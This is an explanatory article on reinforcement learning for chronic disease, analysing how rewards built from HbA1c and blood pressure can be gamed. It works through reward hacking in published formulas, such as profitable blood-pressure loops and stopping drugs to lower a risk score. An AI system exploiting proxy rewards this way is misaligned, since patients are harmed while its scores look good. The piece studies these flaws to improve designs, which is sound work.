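# Reinforcement learning for chronic disease: rewards built from HbA1c and blood pressure targets, and how they can fail patients

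## HbA1c, blood pressure and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the consequences of many decisions which action to take in each situation. Researchers have applied it to type 2 diabetes and hypertension (persistently high blood pressure), two chronic diseases in which clinicians adjust drugs over decades. The program needs a score for how well each decision turned out, which designers usually compute from two routine measurements, glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) and systolic blood pressure (SBP). Patients want a long life with few complications and not too much trouble from treatment, and it is an open question how far a program that improves these measurements also gives them that.

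A hypothetical 72-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes metformin, for decades the usual first drug. Her latest HbA1c is 8.1% and her systolic blood pressure is 148 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). Every three months or so she sees a clinician, who decides whether to leave her treatment alone, raise a dose, add a drug or stop one. Each choice affects what the clinician will find at the next visit, and therefore which choices make sense then.

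### What the two readings measure

Glucose in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, and builds up over the life of the cell. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, so it reflects average blood glucose over the past two to three months. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) gives an average of about 183 mg/dL (10.2 mmol/L) for an HbA1c of 8% and about 154 mg/dL (8.6 mmol/L) for 7%. The conversion is imprecise, since the 95% interval for 8% runs from 147 to 217 mg/dL, which includes the typical average at 7%.

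HbA1c reflects average blood glucose, so it also doesn't show swings. Two people can have the same HbA1c of 7% while one has steady glucose and the other alternates between highs and dangerous lows. The committee notes that the test does not measure hypoglycaemia, meaning blood glucose low enough to cause harm. Anaemia, a recent transfusion or end-stage kidney disease can distort the result too.

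Systolic blood pressure (SBP) is the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts. A cuff measures it in about a minute, and the Indian Health Service's *Diabetes Standards of Care and Resources for Clinicians and Educators* tells clinicians to take it at every visit and to prescribe a home monitor. HbA1c is measured less often. Alosa Health's *Transforming treatment for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025), a guide for primary care clinicians, reports the standard advice to test it every three months until the patient reaches the target, then at least every six months.

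HbA1c and blood pressure both predict complications. Cells in the retina, kidneys and nerves take up glucose without needing insulin, so high blood glucose raises the glucose inside them and disturbs their metabolism. The resulting damage is called microvascular, while heart attacks and strokes, which come from disease in larger arteries, are called macrovascular complications. The best-known figures come from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which enrolled people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. *Glycaemic control is still central in the hierarchy of priorities*, a review by eight diabetes experts, reports that in this study each percentage point lower HbA1c was associated with 37% fewer microvascular complications, 14% fewer heart attacks and 21% fewer deaths related to diabetes. For blood pressure, Adler, Stratton and colleagues (2000), in *Association of systolic blood pressure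 with macrovascular and microvascular complications*, found that each 10 mmHg lower SBP was associated with a 13% lower risk of microvascular complications, 11% for heart attack and 15% for diabetes-related death. These are associations between people's readings and their later outcomes. Randomised trials are needed to test whether lowering a patient's reading with drugs reduces risk by the same amount.

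Whether 8.1% is too high depends on the patient. The committee's goal for many adults is below 7%. For older people, Alosa Health's guide loosens the goal to below 7.5% for those in good health, below 8% for those with several chronic illnesses, and below 8.5% for those in long-term care or with end-stage disease. So the woman's reading needs action if she is fit but is acceptable if she lives in a nursing home. ACP's summary of current American guidance, *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025), says older adults should aim for a blood pressure below 130/80 mmHg where they can reach it safely, or a looser target such as below 140/90 if they are in poor health. People at high cardiovascular or kidney risk should aim for a systolic pressure (the first number) below 120. The woman's systolic pressure of 148 is above all of these targets.

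### What the drugs do

Clinicians can choose from many glucose-lowering drugs. The table lists the main classes and the fall in HbA1c expected from each, in percentage points, according to Alosa Health's guide.

| Class | How it works | Fall in HbA1c | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Reduces the liver's output of glucose | 1–1.5 | Nausea or diarrhoea, in up to 60% of patients |
| Sulfonylureas | Make the pancreas release more insulin | 1–1.5 | Hypoglycaemia, weight gain; low cost |
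| SGLT-2 inhibitors | Make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine | 0.5–1 | Fewer hospital stays for heart failure, slower kidney decline; genital infections, occasionally ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids) |
| GLP-1 receptor agonists | Mimic a gut hormone that promotes insulin release and curbs appetite | 1–1.5 | Weight loss, and with some of them fewer cardiovascular events; nausea |
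| DPP-4 inhibitors | Slow the breakdown of the same gut hormone | 0.5–1 | No clear cardiovascular benefit |
| Pioglitazone | Makes tissues respond better to insulin | 1–1.5 | Weight gain, heart failure, fractures in women |
| Insulin | Supplements the patient's own | Depends on dose | Hypoglycaemia, weight gain |

Tirzepatide, a newer drug that acts on a second gut hormone as well as GLP-1, lowers HbA1c by 2 to 2.5 points.

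For blood pressure, *Hypertension 2026 ADA Guidelines* (2025), a treatment chart from the American Diabetes Association's standards, gives a shorter list of drugs. ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers interfere with a hormone that narrows the arteries, and the chart favours them for patients with coronary disease or protein in the urine. Calcium channel blockers relax the artery walls, and thiazide-like diuretics make the kidneys shed salt and water. Many patients need two or more of these drugs. Any of them can lower blood pressure too far, which may make an older person dizzy on standing up.

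### State, action, reward and return

*Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), describes the Markov decision process, the standard way to express such a problem mathematically.

The *state* is what the program has on record about the patient at a given visit, such as age 72, HbA1c 8.1%, SBP 148 mmHg, kidney function and current drugs. The *action* is the treatment decision, such as adding a sulfonylurea. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that maps every possible state to an action. After each action, the program receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The probability p(s′, r | s, a) describes how patients respond. It is the chance that a patient in state s who receives action a will be in state s′ at the next visit, with reward r.

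A Markov model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a woman collapsed from low glucose last winter and the designer left past hypoglycaemia out of the state, the program cannot distinguish her from a patient who never had an episode.

A good decision today may pay off only later, so the program maximises the *return*, which adds up the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

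The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a designer assumes the woman is in good health, awards one point if her next HbA1c is below 7.5% and another if her next SBP is below 130 mmHg, and sets γ to 0.9. Under a gradual plan, the clinician adds a sulfonylurea in January and a calcium channel blocker in April, then raises the dose of the blood pressure drug in July. Under a fast plan, the clinician adds both drugs in January, raises the dose in April, and changes nothing in July. The readings below are invented.

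| Decision | Weight | Gradual plan: readings three months later | Reward | Fast plan: readings three months later | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 7.2%, 147 mmHg | 1 | 7.2%, 134 mmHg | 1 |
| April | 0.9 | 7.1%, 134 mmHg | 1 | 7.1%, 126 mmHg | 2 |
| July | 0.81 | 7.1%, 126 mmHg | 2 | 7.1%, 124 mmHg | 2 |

The gradual plan has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. The fast plan has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.42, so a program that maximises the return chooses the fast plan. In practice, patients respond differently to the same drug, so the program uses the expected return, which is an average over the possible responses.

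In a slow disease, the choice of the discount factor γ strongly affects how much late complications count. With quarterly visits, ten years includes forty decisions. A reward forty visits away keeps about 1.5% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 67% at γ = 0.99. Kidney damage and loss of sight typically take years to develop, so at the lower discount factor they would barely affect the program's treatment choices, even if the designer had included them in the reward.

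### Why designers reach for biomarkers

Programs are rewarded for HbA1c and blood pressure, rather than directly for keeping patients alive and free of strokes, mainly because deaths and strokes are too rare and happen too late. In SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the GLP-1 drug semaglutide in 3,297 adults aged 50 or over, 2.7% of the placebo group had a nonfatal stroke over a median of 2.1 years, according to Alosa Health's guide. A thousand such patients with quarterly tests would produce more than 8,000 HbA1c results over that time, and 27 nonfatal strokes.

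Long delays make it even harder to learn from outcomes such as strokes. A stroke in the sixth year follows about two dozen quarterly decisions, and the record does not show which of them, if any, contributed. An HbA1c result, by contrast, mostly reflects what the clinician did at the last visit or two, and blood pressure responds faster still. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, expect a patient on two blood pressure drugs to reach a first milestone of progress within six to eight weeks, and allow sixteen weeks for someone whose metformin dose is rising.

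Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, argue that chronic disease suits reinforcement learning better than the intensive care problems the field has concentrated on. They count dozens to hundreds of decision points a year for a patient under long-term management, and they say scheduled measurements supply "dense and informative reward signals". The number of readings depends partly on the program, since one that can order a test or start home monitoring will receive more of them.

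They also call frequent rewards tied to the mechanism of disease the main defence against reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without improving the true objective, or while making it worse. Their cautionary example is the AI Clinician, which learned to treat sepsis from intensive care records, using a reward based on death within 90 days. Later analysis found that its apparent superiority over doctors was partly an artefact of the evaluation method.

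Frequent HbA1c and blood pressure readings make it harder for a program to exploit a chance pattern in a small number of deaths, but they don't prevent it from choosing a treatment that changes the readings without helping the patient. More feedback should lead it to find such a treatment sooner.

Perera and colleagues describe systems that combine short-term rewards based on measures of current health with long-term rewards for outcomes such as survival. Someone still has to decide how to weight them, for example how large a reduction in HbA1c should count as much as preventing a stroke.

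### Proxy reward and patient welfare

Treatment is meant to serve patient welfare, which consists of length of life, freedom from complications, and quality of life after subtracting the harms and burden of the treatment. A reward computed from HbA1c and SBP is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for welfare. Medicine has long called this kind of stand-in a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that a trial uses in place of an outcome patients feel or die from. Alosa Health's guide calls HbA1c a surrogate in this sense and describes the "true goal" of treatment as preventing organ damage and death.

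Drugs that lower HbA1c equally can have different effects on patients' health. Sulfonylureas and GLP-1 receptor agonists both lower HbA1c by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so a reward based on HbA1c alone scores them equally. But sulfonylureas cause hypoglycaemia and weight gain, while GLP-1 receptor agonists cause weight loss and, for several drugs in the class, reduce cardiovascular events. SGLT-2 inhibitors lower HbA1c less, so they score below both. Yet in the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial of 7,020 patients, 5.7% of those on the SGLT-2 inhibitor empagliflozin died over a median of 3.1 years, compared with 8.3% on placebo. A program trained on that reward would still rank empagliflozin below a sulfonylurea, because the reward doesn't count deaths.

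The proxy can also reward treatment that never benefits the patient. According to the guide, intensive glucose control brings little or no benefit to people with limited life expectancy, because microvascular complications take years to appear. With a fixed reward of one point for an HbA1c below 7.5%, the algorithm earns as much for a woman of 88 with advanced dementia as for a newly diagnosed man of 50. Designers can vary the threshold with the patient's health, as Singh and colleagues propose, but the result then depends on how well the patient's record captures frailty.

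Sulfonylureas are riskiest in older adults and in people whose HbA1c is already near 7%, and the woman on the fast plan fits both descriptions by July. Suppose her glucose drops one night in September, and she gets up confused, falls and breaks her wrist. In October her readings are 7.1% and 124 mmHg, so her return is still 4.42.

Her clinician would probably stop the sulfonylurea after learning of her wrist fracture, whatever her HbA1c. In the program, the fall counts as a harm only if the designer included it in the reward. Adding the fracture to the state would not be enough, because the program would use it only to predict her future readings. The program maximises its reward, so her welfare affects its choices only as far as the reward measures it.

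## How biomarkers are written as rewards, and what each formula asks for

A reward based on HbA1c or blood pressure can take several forms. The program can earn points when a reading crosses a threshold, in proportion to how far the reading has fallen since the last visit, or for keeping it within a range. Some designers replace the raw reading with a predicted risk of heart disease, and some add several measures together. All of these rewards encourage lower readings in most patients, but each has its own highest-scoring strategy, and some of these are strategies no clinician would want.

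The strategies below are deduced from published formulas by arithmetic, not observed in trained systems. A real system may never find the strategy that scores highest under its formula, because it learns from limited records and its designers may restrict the drugs it can choose.

### Crossing a threshold

Sun, Bee and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on diabetes records from Singapore. After each decision about glucose-lowering drugs, the program receives

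r = sgn(7 − HbA1c) − 2 × hypo − 4 × final × outcome

Here HbA1c is the result three to six months after the decision, and sgn, the sign function, gives +1 when that result is below 7% and −1 when it is above. *Hypo* is 1 if the patient has a hypoglycaemic episode in the next six months, and 0 otherwise. The last term is zero until the patient's final recorded visit, when it adds 4 points if the patient is alive and free of complications and subtracts 4 if the patient has had a complication or died.

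If a patient's HbA1c falls from 7.2% to 6.9%, the program receives a reward of +1, compared with −1 for no change. If another patient's HbA1c falls from 11% to 8%, the program receives −1, the same as if it had stayed at 11%. If the association between HbA1c and microvascular complications in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study compounds with each point, a three-point fall is associated with about 75% fewer complications and a 0.3-point fall with about 13% fewer. The program therefore receives the higher reward for the change that probably matters less.

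A program that counts future rewards gains from treating the man at 11%, because 8% is on the way to 7%. But if his drugs can't take him below 8%, the threshold gives no reward for treating him. Milestone rewards, which reward partial progress towards a target, reduce this problem. The threshold also has an advantage, because it gives no extra reward for lowering a reading from 6.9% to 5.5%.

The penalty for hypoglycaemia has twice the weight of the HbA1c term, which makes it equal to the 2 points gained when crossing the threshold changes that term from −1 to +1. Suppose a drug raises the chance of getting below 7% by 30 percentage points and the chance of hypoglycaemia by 20. The expected gain is 0.6 and the expected loss is 0.4, so the program prescribes it. Over a single visit, the program favours any drug that adds more to the chance of control than to the chance of hypoglycaemia. Sun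 and colleagues list hypoglycaemia-related admissions among the outcomes they track. If *hypo* counts only those, one hospital admission counts as much as one HbA1c result on the wrong side of 7%, and milder episodes carry no penalty.

Complications and death have the largest weight in the formula, but they are scored last, and the discount factor is 0.9 per visit. A good final outcome is worth 8 points more than a bad one. If that outcome is twenty quarterly visits away, the difference is now worth 8 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.97 points, while a single HbA1c result can be worth 2. The formula also gives every bad outcome the same 4-point penalty, whether it is kidney damage or death.

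If a patient's HbA1c stays above 7%, say at 7.5%, this formula scores an early death higher than five more years of life. The program loses a point at every visit where he misses the target, so a longer life means more lost points. If he dies by the next visit, the program loses 4 points for the death and 1 for the missed target, a total of −5. If he lives through twenty more quarterly visits without complications, the discounted total is about −8.2.

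Sun and colleagues clearly did not intend this, and their system ranks only drugs that separate rules based on clinical guidelines have already allowed. Still, the formula penalizes dangerous treatment less in the patients whose glucose is hardest to control. Scoring the HbA1c result as 2 or 0 instead of +1 or −1 would remove the problem while keeping the same gap between success and failure.

A well-chosen penalty does not guarantee that the trained program will avoid the harm. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) penalised hypoglycaemia in the reward for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, but a standard algorithm still often returned insulin policies that increased hypoglycaemia. With limited data, an algorithm can choose a policy that scores badly even on the reward it is meant to maximise.

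### The size of the fall

*Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ryzhov and colleagues, 2021) rewards improvement since the previous visit. The blood pressure reward is the fall in systolic pressure in mmHg, so it is negative when the pressure rises. If both readings are below 120 mmHg, the reward is zero. The HbA1c reward works the same way, with a threshold of 5.6%.

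Leave the exemption aside for a moment, and write x₀ for the first reading and xₙ for the last. Without discounting, the return is

(x₀ − x₁) + (x₁ − x₂) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ) = x₀ − xₙ

When the reward at each visit is the drop in HbA1c since the previous visit, the total reward is a telescoping sum. Each middle reading is subtracted once and added once, so only the first and last readings remain, and the program cannot change the first. The program gets 2 points for a patient whose HbA1c falls from 9% to 7% straight away and stays there, and also for a patient who spends years at 9% and falls to 7% at the last visit.

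Discounting brings the middle readings back in:

G = x₀ − (1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²xₙ₋₁) − γⁿ⁻¹xₙ

How much they count depends on γ. The table gives the return for two patients who start at 9%, have eight more quarterly readings and finish at 7%.

| Discount factor γ | Falls to 7% at the first of the eight readings | Falls to 7% at the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.96 |

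An extra 21 months at an HbA1c of 9% lowers the program's discounted reward by only 0.14 points when γ = 0.99, but by more than one point when γ = 0.9.

The length of the record also affects what the formula rewards. In a record that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, and the return becomes the starting reading minus a weighted average of all the later ones. Rewarding falls then amounts to rewarding low readings throughout, which is a sensible goal. In a short record, the final reading carries much of the weight. The median patient in the data that Zheng and colleagues used had 12 encounters, and so 11 readings after the first. The last of these carries 90% of the weight at γ = 0.99 and 35% at γ = 0.9.

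The exemption below 120 mmHg is presumably meant to stop the program from earning points for lowering a pressure that is already normal, but it doesn't fully prevent this, and it creates a loop.

| Change in SBP | Both readings below 120? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 125 → 105 | No | +20 |
| 105 → 119 | Yes | 0 |
| 119 → 125 | No | −6 |
| Whole loop | | +14 |

The patient's pressure is back at 125, but the program has gained 14 points. It earned 20 for the fall from 125 to 105 and lost only 6 on the way back up, because rises below 120 carry no penalty. A steadier policy that takes the patient from 125 to 119 and holds her there earns 6 points and then nothing more. So the best-scoring strategy is to treat hard, let the pressure drift up, and treat hard again. Discounting raises the loop's score slightly, to 15.1 at γ = 0.9, because the loss comes two visits after the gain. The reward has no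 term for the dizziness or falls that a pressure of 105 may cause in an older patient. The HbA1c exemption can be exploited in the same way, but for smaller gains. Going from 6.0% to 5.2%, then 5.5%, then back to 6.0% earns 0.3 points.

A program would need fairly precise control of a patient's blood pressure to produce this loop through its treatment choices, so chance is a more realistic worry. Blood pressure varies from visit to visit whatever the clinician does, and a patient whose readings happen to fluctuate around 120 will generate positive rewards even if treatment has no effect. If clinicians tend to give one drug to people with unstable pressure, or if the drug makes pressure less stable, the program will overestimate the drug's value.

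The supplement to Zheng and colleagues' 2020 preprint gives a different formula. It multiplies the fall in SBP by how far the starting reading was above 120, then divides by 17.7, the standard deviation of SBP among the patients. The reward is zero if either reading is below 120. The printed formula has its sign reversed, so it rewards rises, but this must be a mistake because the main text describes a reward for reductions.

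With the sign corrected, this version no longer gives a net reward for repeated swings below 120, but it does for swings above 120. A fall from 150 to 130 earns 20 × 30 / 17.7 = 33.9 points. The rise back to 150 loses only 20 × 10 / 17.7 = 11.3, because it starts closer to 120. The round trip therefore earns 22.6 points. In general, a round trip earns the square of the swing divided by 17.7, so doubling the swing quadruples the gain. The reward also drops abruptly at the threshold, so a fall from 150 to 120 earns 50.8 points but a fall from 150 to 119 earns none.

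### Potential-based shaping

Computer scientists ran into loops of this kind in the 1990s. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

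Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add safely, a practice they call reward shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, known as a potential. Whenever the patient moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Whatever Φ is, the policies that were best before the addition are still best after it. This is because the extra rewards telescope. Over n steps they add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and in a long discounted record the first part shrinks to zero. What is left depends only on the starting state, so every policy receives the same bonus and their ranking does not change. (In a record that ends, the designer has to give the end state a potential of zero, otherwise the last reading affects the total.) *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also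 proves a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of addition can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about how the states behave.

The loop around 120 mmHg breaks this rule. If the potential Φ is minus the SBP and there is no discounting, the move from 105 to 119 should subtract 14 points. The exemption sets that penalty to zero, so the program gains 14 points each time it completes the loop. The designer could instead build the exemption into the potential by setting Φ to minus the SBP or −120, whichever is lower. Moving from 125 to 105 then adds 5 points, 105 to 119 adds none, and 119 to 125 subtracts 5. The program gains nothing by lowering SBP below 120 or by repeating the loop.

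That repair is incomplete because the theorem covers rewards added to another reward, and Zheng and colleagues' blood pressure system has no other reward. If the entire reward had the potential-based form, every policy would earn the same in the long run, so the reward would not favor treating patients over leaving them untreated. The plain fall in SBP avoids this only because it omits the γ in front of the new reading, or because records end.

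Shaping makes more sense when the main reward is for something patients care about. A designer could subtract points for strokes and deaths, and add a potential based on HbA1c and SBP as a guide. The frequent readings would help the program learn faster, and the best policy would still be the one that prevents the most strokes and deaths. The program would still have to learn about strokes from records that contain few of them. But a misleading biomarker would only slow learning, whereas in a reward built only from biomarkers it would change which policy scores highest.

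### Staying inside a band

A reward can also penalise readings that are too low. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) fully specifies such a reward for a system that recommends an insulin dose every hour on the first day after heart surgery. The reward depends on blood glucose, x, in mg/dL.

| Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Reward |
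|---|---|
| Below 70 | −1 |
| 70 to 140 | 3x/175 − 2.2, which climbs from −1 to 0.2 |
| 140 to 180 | 0.2 |
| 180 to 220 | 5.6 − 0.03x, which drops from 0.2 to −1 |
| 220 or above | −1 |

The program also loses 0.001 times the square of the dose. For the largest dose it can recommend, 10 units in an hour, it loses 0.1 points, about as much as when glucose rises by 3 mg/dL in the range from 180 to 220. So the penalty discourages large doses only when the expected benefit is tiny.

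A glucose of 100 mg/dL (5.6 mmol/L), normal for a healthy person, earns a reward of −0.49, slightly worse than the −0.40 for a glucose of 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L). This is defensible for someone in intensive care on intravenous insulin, because it keeps a wide margin from hypoglycaemia and the guideline target is 140 to 180 mg/dL. In a clinic for people with type 2 diabetes, the same reward would push glucose up in patients who were doing well.

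The reward also differs from Desman and colleagues' measure of good control, which is glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The reward is −0.91 for a reading of 75, which is inside that range, and 0.05 for a reading of 185, which is outside it. A program that maximises the reward will sometimes reduce time in range to keep glucose further from the low end. That may well be the right choice, but it will make the system look worse to anyone who judges it by time in range.

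The formula is flat at both ends, so a glucose of 65 and a glucose of 30, which can be fatal, both earn −1. The program still has some incentive to avoid 30, since the longer recovery loses points in later hours. Desman and colleagues use a method that predicts the whole spread of possible returns, so that the program can take account of rare disasters. But even this method cannot distinguish 65 from 30 in the hour they occur, because both receive the same reward. A glucose of 300 also earns −1, so the formula penalises an hour of dangerous hypoglycaemia and an hour of high glucose equally.

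Bands for HbA1c are usually cruder. In *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes*, Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues (2019) give their program each patient's HbA1c as one of three levels: 7% or below, above 7% and up to 9%, and above 9%. The program therefore cannot distinguish 7.1% from 8.9%. The lowest level has no floor, so an HbA1c of 5% counts as well controlled, though a person who injects insulin may reach it only by having frequent episodes of low blood sugar.

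### A predicted risk of heart disease

A designer can use a risk equation to weight each reading instead of choosing thresholds. D'Agostino, Vasan and colleagues derived one in *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008), using data from 8,491 participants in the Framingham study who were aged 30 to 74 and free of cardiovascular disease at the start. It estimates the chance of a first cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, within ten years. Zheng and colleagues use the fall in this risk score between visits as a reward.

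The Framingham Heart Study's *Cardiovascular Disease (10-year risk)* lists the coefficients. For women,

risk = 1 − 0.95012^exp(S − 26.1931)

where S is the sum of 2.32888 × ln(age), 1.20904 × ln(total cholesterol), −0.70833 × ln(HDL cholesterol) and a term for blood pressure, plus 0.52873 for a smoker and 0.69154 for a person with diabetes. The blood pressure term is 2.76157 × ln(SBP) for a woman who takes no blood pressure drugs, and 2.82263 × ln(SBP) for a woman who does.

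So the equation gives a treated woman a higher risk than an untreated woman with the same blood pressure. This is a reasonable prediction, because someone who needs drugs to reach 130 mmHg has probably had high blood pressure for years, and the damage remains. But it does not mean that the drugs caused the extra risk, and a program rewarded for lowering the score can remove the extra risk from the score by stopping the drugs.

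The untreated pressure that gives a woman the same score as 130 mmHg on treatment is

130^(2.82263 / 2.76157) ≈ 145 mmHg

For men, the coefficients are 1.99881 with treatment and 1.93303 without, so a treated pressure of 130 mmHg gets the same score as an untreated pressure of about 153 mmHg. If a man at 130 stops treatment and his pressure rises by less than 23 mmHg, his score improves.

If the 72-year-old woman has never taken a blood pressure drug and a calcium channel blocker lowers her SBP from 147 to 134, her score rises from 24.1% to 25.0%. The program loses 0.9 points even though the drug lowered her blood pressure. If the equation ignored treatment, her score would have dropped to 19.2%. These scores assume that she does not smoke and that her total and HDL cholesterol are 173 and 51 mg/dL, the averages among Zheng and colleagues' patients.

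The distortion occurs only when a patient starts her first blood pressure drug or stops her last one. Once she is taking one drug, adding a second changes the score only through its effect on her blood pressure, and the score moves in the right direction.

It is unclear whether Zheng and colleagues' system has this flaw. Their published paper lists treatment for hypertension among the inputs to the score, the preprint's supplement does not, and neither explains whether that input changes when the system changes the drugs. If it stays fixed, the flaw does not arise. The system they trained on the risk score alone could not exploit the flaw anyway, because it chooses only cholesterol-lowering drugs.

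Their combined system does choose blood pressure drugs. Its reward also includes the change in SBP, which normally penalizes stopping treatment because SBP then rises. Below 120 mmHg, however, the exemption turns that penalty off. If the treatment entry does change, and a woman's SBP would go from 110 on her only drug to 118 without it, the program is rewarded for stopping the drug. That could even be good advice for a frail patient, but the reward would favor it only by coincidence.

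Newer equations have the same feature. The medical calculator website MDCalc gives the coefficients of PREVENT, which the 2025 American hypertension guideline uses to help decide whom to treat. For a woman of 55, PREVENT predicts the same risk at 130 mmHg on treatment as at about 148 mmHg untreated. For a woman of 72, the untreated figure is about 162 mmHg, because each mmHg adds less risk at older ages in the equation, while the risk added for taking drugs stays the same.

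PREVENT treats statins the opposite way. At a typical cholesterol level, recording that a woman takes a statin cuts her predicted odds of a cardiovascular event by 14%, even if her cholesterol hasn't changed. A program rewarded for lowering this score would gain by prescribing a statin to a patient who never takes it. Both terms are fine when a doctor uses the equation as intended, to estimate a patient's risk, but they cause problems when a program can change the inputs. A designer could avoid this by holding the treatment inputs fixed, or by replacing the equation's coefficients with treatment effects measured in randomised trials.

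### Several measures in one number

For their combined system, Zheng and colleagues calculate separate rewards for HbA1c, SBP and cardiovascular risk. They subtract each reward's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and average the three results. This puts quantities with different units on a common scale, but it also fixes how many mmHg of blood pressure count as much as one percentage point of HbA1c.

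One point of HbA1c adds 1 divided by the standard deviation of the HbA1c reward, and 1 mmHg adds 1 divided by the standard deviation of the SBP reward. To find how many mmHg equal one point of HbA1c, divide the SBP reward's standard deviation by the HbA1c reward's. Zheng and colleagues do not report these standard deviations, but they do report those of the patients' readings, which are 14.60 mmHg for SBP and 1.46 points for HbA1c. If the rewards vary in the same proportion, one point of HbA1c is worth 10 mmHg. The standard deviations in the preprint's supplement, 17.7 and 1.58, give about 11 mmHg.

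The true rate is probably higher, because the rewards depend on changes between visits, and blood pressure fluctuates from visit to visit while HbA1c moves slowly. As an invented example, if changes in SBP had a standard deviation of 12 mmHg and changes in HbA1c had one of 0.4 points, one point of HbA1c would count as much as 30 mmHg of SBP.

Whether 10 or 30 is reasonable depends on which complication the patient most wants to avoid. The last column below converts the UK Prospective Diabetes Study's associations into an exchange rate, again assuming that they compound.

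| Outcome | Reduction with 1 point lower HbA1c | Reduction with 10 mmHg lower SBP | mmHg equivalent to 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microvascular complications | 37% | 13% | 33 |
| Heart attack | 14% | 11% | 13 |
| Diabetes-related death | 21% | 15% | 15 |

A patient who most fears blindness should want a rate near 33, and one who most fears a heart attack should want a rate near 13. Rates built on associations are only a rough guide, but they concern patients' health, unlike the standard deviation of blood pressure readings in a New York health system. In a clinic where HbA1c varied less, the same formula would make a point of HbA1c worth more mmHg. With less reliable blood pressure cuffs, the readings would vary more and the program would give blood pressure less weight.

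Sun and colleagues train separate systems for glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol, so they don't have to decide how much a change in HbA1c is worth relative to a change in blood pressure. As a result, none of the rewards includes the total number of drugs a patient takes. Other researchers convert everything into quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by their quality. They still have to choose weights, but the weights are explicit, so others can dispute them.

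Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a better reward would also include adverse events such as hypoglycaemia. But adding hypoglycaemia by the same method would perversely penalise each episode less in clinics where it is more common. If 1% of visits in a clinic's records follow an episode, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable for hypoglycaemia is about 0.1, so the penalty for each episode is about 10 standard deviations. At 10% of visits, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the penalty falls to about 3.3.

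## Randomised trials of glucose targets

Anyone who builds a reward on HbA1c assumes that a drug which lowers it also improves the patient's prospects. Drug developers have relied on the same assumption for decades, because a trial that measures HbA1c can finish in six months while a trial that counts deaths takes years. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which such a surrogate endpoint is safe, and several large trials of glucose targets show how far HbA1c meets them.

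### When a marker can stand in for an outcome

Most later work starts from a definition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. As *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for judging surrogates, explains it, a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice researchers check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis:

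1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the outcome.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, it requires

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Patients who reach the same HbA1c must do equally well whether or not they took the drug. A correlation between HbA1c and death satisfies only the third condition.

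An invented example shows how a drug can lower HbA1c and still harm patients. Two groups of 1,000 similar people differ only in whether they take the drug. Over five years, people whose HbA1c is 8% or above have a 10% chance of dying, and people below 8% have a 6% chance. The drug brings 400 people below 8%. In one version of the example it has no other effect, and in the other it also damages the heart, adding 3 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

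| Group | Deaths at 8% or above | Deaths below 8% | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 60 of 600 | 24 of 400 | 84 |
| Drug that only lowers HbA1c | 20 of 200 | 48 of 800 | 68 |
| Drug that also damages the heart | 26 of 200 | 72 of 800 | 98 |

The harmful drug doubles the number of people below 8% and causes 14 extra deaths. Yet low readings still correlate with fewer deaths among the people who take it, as 9% of those with low readings die, compared with 13% of those with high readings. Pooling them with the untreated group doesn't reveal the harm either, because 8% of people with low readings die, compared with 10.8% of those with high readings. The harm is visible when people with similar readings are compared. Among those with low readings, 9% of people on the drug die, compared with 6% of people off it. A program that earned a point for every HbA1c below 8% would prescribe the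 drug to everyone.

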